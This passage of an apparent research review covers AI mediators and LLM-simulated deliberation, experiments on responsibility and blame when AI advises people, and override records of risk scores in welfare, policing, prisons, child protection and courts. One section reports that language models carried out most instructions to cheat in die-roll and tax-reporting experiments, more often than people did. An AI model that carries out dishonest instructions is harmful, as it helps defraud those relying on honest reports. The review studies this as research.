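The experiments did not measure whether participants reasoned together. Participants wrote to the system instead of talking to each other, and the main test of the system was how they rated its statements. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, argues that a popular statement could mean that people had worked through their differences, or that the model had produced wording nobody minded. The change in participants' views is some evidence against the second explanation, though people may also move towards a statement because it appears to be what the group thinks. Flechtner accepts that the result may be right but considers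 it "underdetermined", and proposes measuring how participants' reasons relate to their preferences before and after.

Agreement was also the goal in these experiments, whereas a benefits committee has to get the facts right. All three of the committee's members could endorse a clear, balanced statement that omitted the employer's letter.

Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, accept the result of Tessler and colleagues but object to using such a mediator in a binding process. They argue that a model is unsuitable, however well it performs, if nobody can reconstruct why it emphasised one argument over another, just as an accurate vote count would be unsuitable if nobody could audit it. They propose using a published rule to select the arguments that voters see, based on endorsements and links between arguments that anyone can check. In simulations, the rule's selections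 covered nearly as many of the available reasons as the best possible selection, but on that measure it did no better than random selection when every submission gave proper reasons. It did better than random selection at ordering the arguments, and when some submissions gave no reasons.

The comparison with vote counting is imperfect. A count has one correct answer, but voters cannot tell from the total whether it is right, whereas members of a group can read a draft statement and say that it misrepresents them. Members cannot object so easily to an argument they never saw, so the case for an auditable rule is stronger when software chooses what people read than when it drafts a text they can reject.

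### Language models that deliberate with each other

Some proposals go further and replace the participants with language models, so that a government could preview a citizens' assembly. Flechtner reports 1,980 runs with groups of five models, covering 12 topics from real assemblies and 11 combinations of models and settings. The models discussed the topic for two rounds in two thirds of the runs. The rest had no discussion and served as a baseline.

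The discussions were polite and well argued. They averaged 2.94 out of 4 on an automated measure of justification, respect and engagement, compared with 2.98 for people in a European deliberative poll. Flechtner used the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for human assemblies, to test whether the models had also reasoned together.

Each participant rates a list of considerations, such as the importance of cost, and ranks several policies. For every pair of participants, let r_C be the correlation between their ratings of the considerations and r_P the correlation between their policy rankings. The index is:

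DRI = 1 − 2 × the average of |r_C − r_P| over all pairs

Two people score 1 if they agree on policies exactly as much as they agree on considerations, even if they disagree on both. If r_C is 0.6 and r_P is 0.1, they score 0, because they share many considerations but draw different conclusions from them. Groups therefore score higher when their members share an understanding of the disagreement, whether or not they agree.

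Human assemblies gained about 0.10 on this index. Models with detailed instructions to deliberate gained about 0.03 (95 percent confidence interval −0.004 to 0.076). They did best on a practical question about a bridge and got worse on contested ones, including a policy on begging. The models' answers started out about a third as varied as people's. During discussion, people's views became more alike, while the models' moved slightly apart.

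Flechtner calls this combination of politeness and poor integration of perspectives the deliberative deficit. Giving the models profiles based on real citizens made them more varied than people but did not improve their scores, though this was a pilot with 60 discussions. The discussions also had only two short rounds, whereas a citizens' assembly usually hears experts over several days. The results come from models talking to each other, so they do not show that people reason badly when a model drafts their statement.

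Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested whether such models represent the public and whether they respond to each other. The researchers asked 640 simulated Koreans eight policy questions from national surveys. The main model's answers differed from the survey results by an average of 31 percentage points per question. The simulation correctly predicted which of two demographic groups favoured a policy more in only 49 of the 110 comparisons where the surveys showed a difference.

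In the debates, six simulated citizens with evenly divided opinions discussed a question for three rounds, and between 35 and 50 percent changed sides. The researchers then ran the same simulation without letting the participants see each other's contributions. In five of the six language models tested, the groups ended with nearly the same division of opinion as in the debates, so the changes of side are not good evidence of persuasion. These monologues also scored at least as well as the debates on justification, respect and concern for the common good, which means that such scores cannot show whether participants took each other's arguments into account.

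Jang and colleagues ran a harder test, using a real deliberative poll that South Korea held in 2017 on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. They created 498 simulated citizens from the records of people who had answered the poll's first survey. Among members of the real panel who chose a side, 57.0 percent initially favoured resuming construction, 59.3 percent did after studying the material, and 59.2 percent did after three days of discussion. The panels simulated with six different models started with anywhere from 29 to 89 percent in favour, and after debating, all six had a majority for stopping construction. The models could give the real outcome when asked directly, so a lack of information about it does not explain the failure.

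The apparent source of an argument strongly affected whether simulated citizens changed sides. In every model, fewer did so when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no named source. When the researchers labelled the same argument as the simulated citizen's own earlier statement, between 81 and 93 percent changed sides. The simulation lacked the experts and moderators of the real session, but a government that relied on it would have received the wrong answer.

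### Helping a discussion or replacing it

Jang and colleagues think it is more promising to use models to find arguments for people to examine, although they could not test whether those arguments match the range of views in the population. Flechtner similarly distinguishes a tool, whose output people assess for themselves, from an "epistemic agent", whose output they accept as an already reasoned contribution.

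Whether software replaces discussion depends on how people use it. GPT-3.5 could hold a conversation, but when it served as a devil's advocate, the participants still had to answer its questions. COMPAS gave only a yes or no, yet it replaced part of the discussion whenever a divided group used its answer to break the tie. The Habermas Machine falls between the two, because people supplied the opinions and criticisms but did not exchange them directly.

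A city could ask a model for the strongest objections to refusing a hardship claim, and the committee could check each one against the file. If the city instead simulated a committee and reported that five of six simulated members favoured refusal, the real committee would have nothing to check. The report would also give the false impression that people who could defend their votes had discussed the claim.

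### Strangers in a chatroom

None of these experiments with people studied a standing committee that decides real cases. In the recidivism experiments, the participants were strangers who chose avatars to hide their identities, and the software removed anyone who was inactive for more than two minutes. A wrong answer cost participants a small bonus. The Korean poll informed a real decision, but its participants deliberated without an AI adviser.

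Members of a standing committee know each other and often have a chair who can end the discussion. Someone who objects to the software's advice may need a colleague's support later, which could discourage dissent. But members who trust each other may find it easier to disagree, and over several months they could learn which kinds of cases the software gets wrong. Committee members may also receive AI-generated material without knowing it, as Birmingham's safety advisory group did.

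A city could test its own committee by giving it the summary before the discussion for some randomly chosen files and after a first vote for others. Independent reviewers could then check the decisions, including the unanimous ones, against the complete files.

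## Experiments and surveys on who feels responsible and who is blamed

How a committee member treats automated advice may depend on what she expects to happen if the decision goes wrong. She may feel less responsible because a machine advised her, and others may blame her less. These effects can occur separately, because someone who follows the software to avoid being blamed for ignoring it could still feel fully responsible for the result.

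### When a machine acts for someone

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people are less honest when a machine acts for them. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and were paid for the numbers reported, from one US cent for a one to six cents for a six, so they could earn more if the reported numbers were higher than the ones they saw.

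In the first study, 597 Americans were split into four groups. One group reported die rolls themselves, and the other three instructed a simple program to report them. The second group wrote rules giving the number the program should report for each face of the die. The third chose one of three sets of past reports for the program to imitate, only one of which was honest. The fourth set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A second study, with 801 participants, let people choose whether to delegate, and about half did.

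In both studies, about 95 percent of people who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75 percent of those who wrote rules, 50 percent of those who chose past reports and 15 percent of those who used the dial. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating easier because people never have to tell the machine to lie.

The figure for the dial probably exaggerates this effect. Only one of the seven positions counted as honest, so people turning the dial at random would have seemed honest about 14 percent of the time. The fall from 95 to 75 percent, which the researchers had not expected, is more convincing because those participants had to write down each false number.

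None of this shows that participants felt less responsible. Köbis and colleagues asked about moral emotions afterwards but found no clear pattern.

Delegating an act also differs from taking advice. A caseworker who sees a red score still makes the decision herself. The manager who orders the scoring system is more like the participants with the dial. He can ask a supplier to "reduce overpayments" without writing a rule that refuses eligible people, and he may prefer not to know how the software reduces them.

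In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human or a language model. They did not clearly ask the model to cheat more than the human, but the model was much more likely to comply when told to cheat. People carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of instructions to cheat as much as possible in this study and a similar one about declaring income for tax, although refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 60 percent in the tax study and 95 percent in the die study. An explicit ban at the end of the instructions reduced the models' compliance the most. Developers have since replaced the four models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the rates may be out of date. But a manager who replaces staff with software loses subordinates who might have refused an improper instruction, and would need some other safeguard.

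### When a machine only advises

Advice from software does not seem to relieve people of responsibility more than advice from a person. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which people felt the same level of shared responsibility whether the advice came from an AI or a human.

People may take more responsibility for a mistake when their teammate is an AI than when it is a person. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked participants to imagine a bank's lending team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The story didn't show which team member was at fault. In the first of four studies, with 302 participants, people rated their own responsibility at 47.8 out of 100 with an AI teammate and 40.8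 with a human one. The difference was about 10 points in two later studies. Nyilasy and colleagues explain that people see an AI as less free to act differently, so they assign more of the responsibility to the human.

These experiments compared two kinds of team, and no participant imagined deciding alone, so they don't show that a caseworker who used to work alone would feel more responsible once she had a score. If a city replaced one of two caseworkers with software, the other might feel 7 to 10 points more responsible, but that increase would be smaller than the responsibility the replaced caseworker had felt. The studies were also not preregistered, and participants judged mistakes they had never made.

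The choices available to people may affect how responsible they feel more than who advises them does. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw an automated system and rated their own moral responsibility. Those who had only one action to choose felt less responsible than those who had two, four or six. A caseworker whose screen offers only a "Confirm" button would formally make the decision, but she might reasonably feel that someone else made it.

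### The moral crumple zone

Other people might still blame her, which would put her in a moral crumple zone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes the term from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb blame, protecting the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators thought there was too much water in the system, so they turned off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the instrument operators used instead was misleading. Managers had also ignored persistent problems with the plant's filters. News coverage still focused on human error. A presidential commission described problems throughout the system but also wrote that the accident would have been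 minor "except for human failures".

Elish makes a similar argument about Air France Flight 447, whose crash in 2009 killed 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew responded wrongly. Airbus knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the part, but had not yet done so on this plane. American news reports emphasised the pilots' mistakes. Under US aviation rules, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft, even if a computer does most of the flying.

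Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25 radiation machine to give patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and investigators had months to find it before the story became public. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents in which the operator could see that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to correct it.

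A few chosen cases cannot show how common this is, and Elish writes about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. Her idea also depends on how much control the person had. The three members of the hardship committee could have opened the file and rejected the summary, so blaming them would not be unfair in the way that blaming the reactor operators was.

People also assign some responsibility to the machine. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) compared warning systems in cars. Participants shared responsibility between the driver and the system when the system used AI, but not when it was purely mechanical. An injured person cannot sue a warning system, so assigning it responsibility does little to help them.

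### Doctors before mock jurors

Studies of mock jurors test how people judge a professional who had the authority to reject the advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave a representative sample of American adults a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the usual dose of a chemotherapy drug or an unusual dose five times as large. The doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, so a higher rating implies a lower risk of liability.

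Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with American and German adults and with German doctors. The doctors' views matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries. The table gives the average ratings, and the last column shows how much higher they were, on average, for doctors who followed the AI.

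| Participants | Followed advice to give usual dose | Rejected advice to give usual dose | Followed advice to give unusual dose | Rejected advice to give unusual dose | Average gain from following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 | 1.2 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 | 0.4 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 | 0.2 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 | 0.5 |

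A doctor who rejected advice to give the usual dose gave the unusual one, so the first two columns differ in both the dose and the doctor's agreement with the AI. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose shows the effect of agreement more clearly. In 2020, doctors who gave the usual dose were rated 5.77 when the AI had recommended it and 4.55 when it had not. The corresponding ratings for the unusual dose were 5.09 and 3.87. Agreeing with the AI therefore raised participants' ratings by 1.22 points for either dose, while following ordinary medical practice by giving the usual dose raised them by only 0.68 points.

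Legal scholars had warned that doctors would risk liability by following unusual AI advice. Judging by the ratings, rejecting it would not protect them. But among American adults, the effect of agreement was only about a third as large in 2023 as in 2020. Tacconelli and colleagues correctly emphasise that the overall pattern was the same, but the incentive to follow the AI looks much weaker in the newer data. The two studies worded the question slightly differently, so some of the drop may reflect the wording rather than a change in attitudes.

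Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 participants, led by Michael Bernstein. Participants considered radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI had detected it. Bernstein warns that this could leave a radiologist who misses an abnormality worse off than if no AI had been used.

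The order of work also affects blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up experiment in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a scan that an AI had flagged. Nearly 75 percent found that the radiologist had failed to meet the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result already available, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result. The extra reading showed that the radiologist had formed an independent view, although it did not help the patient in this story.

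The same team had previously found that jurors were more lenient when they knew how often the AI made mistakes. This makes sense because a doctor has a better reason to dismiss an alarm if many alarms are false. A hospital that does not measure its system's error rate therefore leaves its doctors with a weaker defence and less basis for deciding when to disagree with the system.

### Why a cautious professional follows the advice

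The jurors' reactions can give doctors a reason to follow advice that they think is probably wrong. Let q be the probability that the advice is right for a particular patient. A doctor is held liable with probability f if she follows advice that proves wrong, and with probability d if she departs from advice that proves right. Her risk of liability is therefore (1 − q) × f if she follows the advice and q × d if she departs from it. Following the advice carries the lower risk whenever q is greater than f/(f + d).

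If f and d are equal, following the advice is safer for the doctor when it is more likely right than wrong. That is also the best policy for patients if both kinds of error do equal harm. Suppose instead that d is 75 percent, as in the experiment with a single reading, and f is 25 percent, a figure invented for this example. Following is then safer whenever the advice has more than a 25 percent chance of being right. A doctor who thinks the advice is probably wrong, with only a 30 percent chance of being right, would still reduce her risk of liability from 22.5 percent to 17.5 percent by following it.

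If an extra reading lowered d to 53 percent and left f unchanged, her risk from departing would fall to about 16 percent, and she could safely use her own judgement. But according to AJMC's report on the follow-up experiment (2026), nobody knows whether an extra reading would also reduce liability when the AI misses an abnormality. If it reduced f in the same proportion as d, the incentive to follow the AI would be as strong as before.

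In radiology, the incentive also depends on what the AI recommends. A radiologist who follows a false alarm from the AI orders another scan, and the patient is unlikely to sue over it. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues that radiologists therefore have good reason not to disagree with the AI, while patients are left with anxiety and further tests. But a radiologist who sees something suspicious on a scan the AI marked as normal can also order another scan at little legal risk. The cautious policy is therefore to investigate anything that either the radiologist or the AI flags, rather than to always agree with the AI.

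A cautious caseworker might behave differently because other kinds of error come to light in her work. If she pays a claim with a red score and it turns out to be fraudulent, an audit may find the error. If she refuses a valid claim with the same score, nobody may ever notice unless the claimant appeals.

AI advice may excuse people no more than human advice does. In an experiment by Leib and colleagues, evaluators could spend real money to punish people who had made selfish choices after receiving AI advice, human advice or none. Compared with no advice, advice to be selfish reduced the punishment and advice to be generous increased it. The punishment did not depend on whether the advice came from an AI or a person, although evaluators considered people more responsible when they had followed an AI. A consultant's report might therefore protect an official from punishment as well as a software-generated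 score would. However, the experiment concerned selfish choices, and people may judge honest mistakes differently.

### Blame for officials and agencies

Leib and colleagues cite research in which people felt less moral outrage when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did. If citizens react to benefit decisions in the same way, a city that automates these decisions could face less protest over discriminatory refusals. But citizens who feel less outrage at a decision may still blame the agency that bought the software.

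The official who works with the software may not benefit either. Nyilasy and colleagues also asked participants to judge a bank employee as outside observers, and in cases of serious harm they rated the employee's responsibility at 65.6 out of 100 when the teammate was an AI and 51.4 when it was a person. Public anger could therefore decrease while more of the remaining blame falls on one employee, which would resemble a moral crumple zone. However, the study concerned a bank and asked about responsibility rather than anger.

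A proper test of Elish's idea would change only how much control the official had. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, come close to this in an experiment with 300 adults on AI-assisted legal decisions. But their three scenarios varied what the AI did, how much authority the human had and whether the human could intervene together, so any of these could explain a difference in blame. A better experiment would describe the same software and wrongful refusal to all participants, but tell some that the caseworker had an hour with the file and others that she had two minutes. If both groups blamed her equally, they would be ignoring her lack of control.

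### Imagined cases and people's accounts of themselves

The mock jurors read a short story and answered alone. Real jurors hear experts from both sides and deliberate with each other, and many malpractice cases settle before reaching them. Deliberation could make the AI's recommendation more influential, as it did for the groups that followed COMPAS more often than individuals did, or a good expert witness could weaken its influence. The stories also begin with a harmed patient, so they cannot be used to measure how often following or rejecting the advice would cause harm.

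Surveys can ask civil servants, doctors and company directors how often they use AI output unchecked, but the answers depend on how people describe their own work. The experiments by Köbis and colleagues show how uncertain such descriptions can be. Participants classified 25 percent of their own written instructions as requests for some cheating, while independent readers classified 40 percent that way and a language model 26 percent. The participants may have been too lenient with themselves, or the readers too suspicious. "Checked" is at least as vague as "cheating", and a committee member who spent four minutes on a summary might sincerely say she had checked it.

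Stated preferences can also differ from behaviour. After doing the task themselves and delegating it, 74 percent of participants in the studies with written instructions said they would rather do it themselves in future. Yet about half of those in the second study had delegated when they had the choice. The two groups were different people using different interfaces, so the figures do not prove that anyone was inconsistent. An office that wants to know whether its staff check AI output would still learn more by comparing what they say with records of which files they opened and for how long.

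## Records of deployed systems in welfare, child protection and courts

An office that uses scores every day builds up a record of what officials did with each one. Unlike the chatroom experiments, these records cover decisions about real claimants, prisoners and families. Most come from fixed-rule programs and statistical scores, which public offices used for years before language models appeared.

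### Three systems that officials rarely overruled

From 2014 to 2019, job centres in Poland used a fixed-rule program to sort unemployed people into three profiles. The program took eight facts from the register, such as age and education, and a counsellor entered sixteen more answers during an interview. The program then added up points and proposed a profile. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help, while those in the third, about one in three unemployed people, could get almost none.

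Counsellors were free to change the proposed profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* cites a 2015 ministry figure showing that they had changed only 0.58 percent of profiles, although 49.3 percent of counsellors had done so at least once. Later research still put the share of changed profiles below 4 percent. Counsellors who changed a profile had to type a justification and saw a warning that the system recorded every change. Each counsellor was responsible for 234 people on average in 2014, and 69 percent of interviews in 2015 lasted four minutes or less. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. *How Context Matters*, which examines the same program, argues that research on human oversight has focused on the limits of human thinking and neglected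 such working conditions.

Unemployed people could do little about their profiles. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire from them, some never learned which profile they had, and the law provided no appeal. The ministry also kept the scoring rules secret until a court decided in 2016 that they were public information. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, rather than the government, should have specified which data the program used, and the government then abolished the program. The courts did hold the ministry to account, but the 2018 ruling concerned the program's legal basis and did not establish whether any person's profile was correct.

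Spanish police have used a program called VioGén since 2007 to assess the risk to women who report domestic violence. An officer enters a woman's answers to a series of questions, and the software produces a score from no risk to extreme risk. Police are trained to overrule the score when the evidence requires it, but officials quoted in The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) said police accept it about 95 percent of the time.

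Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit, gives the same figure and reports that only 35 percent of women knew their score. A woman who doesn't know that the police rated her risk as low has no reason to tell them what their questions missed. Eticas (2024) says it had offered the interior ministry an internal audit, but it never took place. In the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, the criminologist Juan José Medina says that nobody has systematically studied how VioGén influences the police or the courts. The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the government announced a major overhaul in January 2025.

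Prisons in Catalonia use a statistical tool called RisCanvi to help decide on parole, temporary leave and transfers. Staff interview each prisoner every six months and enter 10 or 43 risk factors, and the program rates the risk of outcomes such as violent reoffending as low, medium or high. About a hundred "validators" then check whether the rating fits the information. An official told AlgorithmWatch that the validators' assessment matches the program's in at least 95 percent of cases (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*).

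A prisoner would find it very hard to contest the result, because judges regard the decision as the prison administration's. In February 2025 the Catalan justice department was preparing to recalibrate RisCanvi, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025). RisCanvi was still in use in July 2026, when *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026) criticised both Spanish systems.

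### How much a low override rate can show

Martínez Cristóbal argues that human oversight of these systems is ineffective in practice, partly because officials fear being blamed for contradicting the software. This explanation is plausible, but how often officials override the software is not enough to establish that they defer to it.

The same override rate can go with very different error rates. Suppose a program gives yes-or-no advice that is wrong in 5 percent of cases, and officials override it in 3 percent of cases. If every override corrects a mistake, officials correct 60 percent of the mistakes and 2 percent of all decisions remain wrong, the lowest error rate possible with that many overrides. If every override replaces a right answer with a wrong one, 8 percent of decisions are wrong.

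If a program is wrong in a share *e* of cases and officials override a smaller share *o*, they can correct at most *o*/*e* of its errors. This limit is useful only to someone who knows the error rate. If the program were wrong in just 1 percent of cases, officials who overrode 3 percent would make at least two unnecessary changes for every error they corrected.

If the Polish program had been wrong in 5 percent of cases, counsellors, who changed 0.58 percent, could have corrected at most about 12 percent of its errors. The true error rate may have been higher. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd*, found that the program used unreliable data, misapplied a psychometric model and had a formula adjusted to fit assumptions made in advance. The ministry had already decided roughly what share of people each profile should contain. It is therefore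 hard to say what a correct profile would have been, and the error rate cannot be calculated without knowing that.

According to an official report from 2014, RisCanvi had rated 77 percent of reoffenders as medium or high risk (its sensitivity) and 57 percent of prisoners who did not reoffend as low risk (its specificity). AlgorithmWatch wrongly describes sensitivity as the share of flagged prisoners who reoffended. An outside researcher calculated from the same data that 82 percent of RisCanvi's predictions of reoffending were wrong.

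These three figures are consistent if about 11 percent of prisoners reoffended. Of every 1,000 prisoners, the program would then have flagged 85 of the 110 who reoffended and 383 of the 890 who did not. It would have been wrong about 408 prisoners: the 383 it flagged who did not reoffend and the 25 reoffenders it missed. Validators who changed 5 percent of the ratings could have corrected at most 50 of those errors, or about 12 percent.

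That calculation is unfair to the validators, because a rating of medium risk does not mean that a prisoner will reoffend. Of the 468 flagged prisoners, 85 (about 18 percent) reoffended, compared with about 5 percent of the rest. The ratings were therefore informative, but nobody could have known which of the flagged prisoners would reoffend. Overriding the ratings more often might not have helped the prisoners either. The researcher Castillo Ocaranza reports that Catalonia's tool is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient.

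VioGén's failures are harder to interpret. The New York Times reports that 14 percent of women rated as low risk, and 8 percent of those rated as negligible risk, later reported further harm. Judges reviewed 98 killings of women whom the program had assessed, and 55 of the victims had a negligible or low score. The scores plainly understated the danger to some women, but to judge how often officers should have overruled them, an investigator would need to know how many other women had low scores and what evidence the officers had at the time. Police protection also affects the outcome. If a woman with a high score receives protection and her husband stays away, her score looks like a false alarm in the record, although the warning may have saved her.

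An override rate can also miss discretion that officials use before the score appears. Polish counsellors had to choose from 22 reasons why a person had difficulty taking up work, and homelessness was not among them. For homeless people, some ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. Others made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile regardless of the points. Override statistics would not count a counsellor who chose the answers to get the result she wanted.

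The rate also excludes people whom the program never assessed. Ara reports that 7,302 prisoners were involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022, and that 5,785 of them had no valid assessment at the time.

### A fault in the scores

Researchers can separate deference from agreement by finding cases where the advice was wrong for a known reason. Experimenters plant wrong advice in the laboratory, but deliberately giving it to child-protection staff would be unethical. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault accidentally gave staff wrong advice.

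The county's hotline staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had a statistical score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records, that estimates how likely a child is to enter foster care or be reported again. If any child in the case has a foster-care score of 18 or more, the program marks the case for "mandatory" investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close it.

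The county later discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for some of the program's inputs, so staff had seen scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores and compared cases in which staff had seen similar scores. This is a natural experiment because the error changed the advice and was outside the researchers' control. If staff had simply followed the displayed score, they would have investigated cases with the same score at the same rate, whether or not it was correct.

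When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, staff investigated almost 60 percent of cases, compared with about 30 percent of the others in that range. Their suspicions seem to have been justified, because after an investigation the county offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases but only 15 percent of the others.

Staff were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They treated most of these cases much like others with the same displayed score, except at the top of the scale, where they investigated 66 percent of all cases marked as mandatory and 57 percent of those marked by mistake. The mistaken marks thus had less influence, but perhaps still some, since staff investigated about 45 percent of cases overall. This comparison is rough because families marked by mistake may also have had higher risks than average.

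Staff did take the tool into account. Of the cases that met the recalculated threshold for mandatory investigation, they investigated 58 percent before the tool was introduced and 71 percent afterwards. The overall rate of investigation did not change, but the share of investigated cases that led to no services fell from 63 to 56 percent. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that the tool had significantly widened or narrowed racial disparities.

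Allegheny's staff closed about a third of the cases marked as mandatory, although each closure needed approval. Extra paperwork therefore cannot fully explain Poland's 0.58 percent. The Allegheny staff had learned the job before the score existed, and they could open the original records, which still contained the history that the program had misread as zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues accept that newer staff might behave differently. The fault was also easy to discover by reading the record. A mistake about something that no database contains, like the takeover of the employer in the hardship case, would be harder to catch.

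The recalculated score is the one the program should have displayed, but it could also have been wrong about the child. The county's later offers of services are better evidence, but they exist only for the families it investigated.

The tool gave staff a number without an explanation, so they could not have told a parent why a score was high. Staff could still give their own reasons, based on the call and the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues praise the county for disclosing the fault, which they say organisations rarely do. A family whose score was wrong could hardly have discovered the missing inputs on its own.

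### A trial with child-protection teams

A randomised trial can also show whether advice improves what happens to people. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, ran one with a sample of 4,681 in an American county where reports of maltreatment go to a team of about five social workers. The teams meet on weekday mornings, discuss each report, take notes and decide whether to send an investigator. They resemble the hardship committee much more than the strangers in the chatroom experiments did.

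In a study by Grimon and Mills, child-protection teams could consult a statistical score for a random selection of families. The score, from 1 to 20, predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. The teams consulted it in at least 73 percent of decisions. For the other families, they worked as before. Grimon and Mills linked the child-protection records to hospital records, so the result did not depend on the agency's own opinion of its decisions.

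Children in the group with the score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of harm, based on conditions that doctors associate with maltreatment, fell by 0.05 standard deviations. The teams investigated more of the children who were coming to harm and fewer of those in better health, without investigating more families overall.

The teams also did not investigate more of the children with high scores. An auditor who measured how often they followed the score might have concluded that they were ignoring it. Grimon and Mills think the score helped by summarising a family's history quickly, which left the team more time to discuss what had changed and whether a visit would do any good. Meeting notes fit this explanation, because teams with the score wrote more about family structure and recent changes. The gains were largest in complex cases, including those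 where workers had expressed uncertainty.

This is the best evidence so far that automated advice can improve deliberation in a real institution, but the evidence about why it worked is weaker. Nobody assigned the teams different ways of discussing a case, so the changes in the notes could be a side effect of having the score rather than the reason it helped. Another trial of a similar tool found slightly shorter discussions, but the pandemic disrupted it and it could not detect effects on children.

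The trial also provides some evidence about unequal treatment. Without the score, teams investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children with similar risks. When they had the score, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children, and Grimon and Mills did not detect an increase in harm as a result. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income fell by about half, but these changes could be due to chance, and only 4 percent of the children were Black.

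Grimon and Mills estimate that teams using the score did better than the score would have done alone. They used a statistical model for this comparison because legal and practical obstacles ruled out a group in which the software decided. Their result differs from the average in the synthesis by Vaccaro and colleagues, where people with AI did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. The social workers knew details of the current allegation that the software lacked, which may explain the difference.

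The decisions improved, but the families did not get a better chance to contest them. When a team decides not to investigate, the family often never learns that someone reported them. If the team wrongly leaves a child at home, the child loses the state's protection, and probably nobody will ask the team to explain its decision.

### Scores in court

Unlike social workers, judges usually decide alone and must answer to a higher court. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023), Imai and colleagues tested whether a score called the Public Safety Assessment changed decisions about people awaiting trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The score uses a defendant's age and record to estimate the risk that he will miss a court date or commit another offence. The case number determined whether a judge saw the score.

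Across 1,891 cases, the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. It may have made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men it rated as risky, but the evidence for this was weak. It seemed to have little effect on racial differences. Grimon and Mills point out that the trial covered only one judge, so another judge might have responded differently.

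An override rate could not have shown this, because a judge who usually agrees with a score might have made the same decisions without it.

Stevenson and Doleac found a larger effect on sentencing in Virginia (*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, 2024). The state gave judges a points score for people convicted of non-violent crimes and recommended alternatives to prison for those with low scores. The researchers compared sentences before and after the change, and for defendants just above and just below the cut-off. Sentences were longer for defendants with higher scores and shorter for those with lower scores. The change produced no clear fall in reoffending, and judges seemed to rely on the score less over time.

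Judges departed from the score most systematically for young defendants. Youth raises the score because young people reoffend more often, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency. These overrides would be errors if the only aim of a sentence were to prevent crime. But a judge may also think that a nineteen-year-old is less to blame than a man of forty, and the score was never meant to measure blame.

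Other overrides are harder to defend. In a study of bail in Kentucky described by De-Arteaga and colleagues, Alex Albright found that judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the scores more. Together these patterns widened the racial gap in detention. Researchers had seen similar selective adherence in one of the Dutch experiments on advice about teachers.

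De-Arteaga and colleagues also mention a natural experiment in Maryland, where people sometimes made mistakes when calculating recommended sentences. Judges tended to accept mistakenly short recommendations for violent crimes but to discount those that were mistakenly long. Since these were human errors in applying guidelines, the pattern suggests that uneven correction is not limited to software advice.

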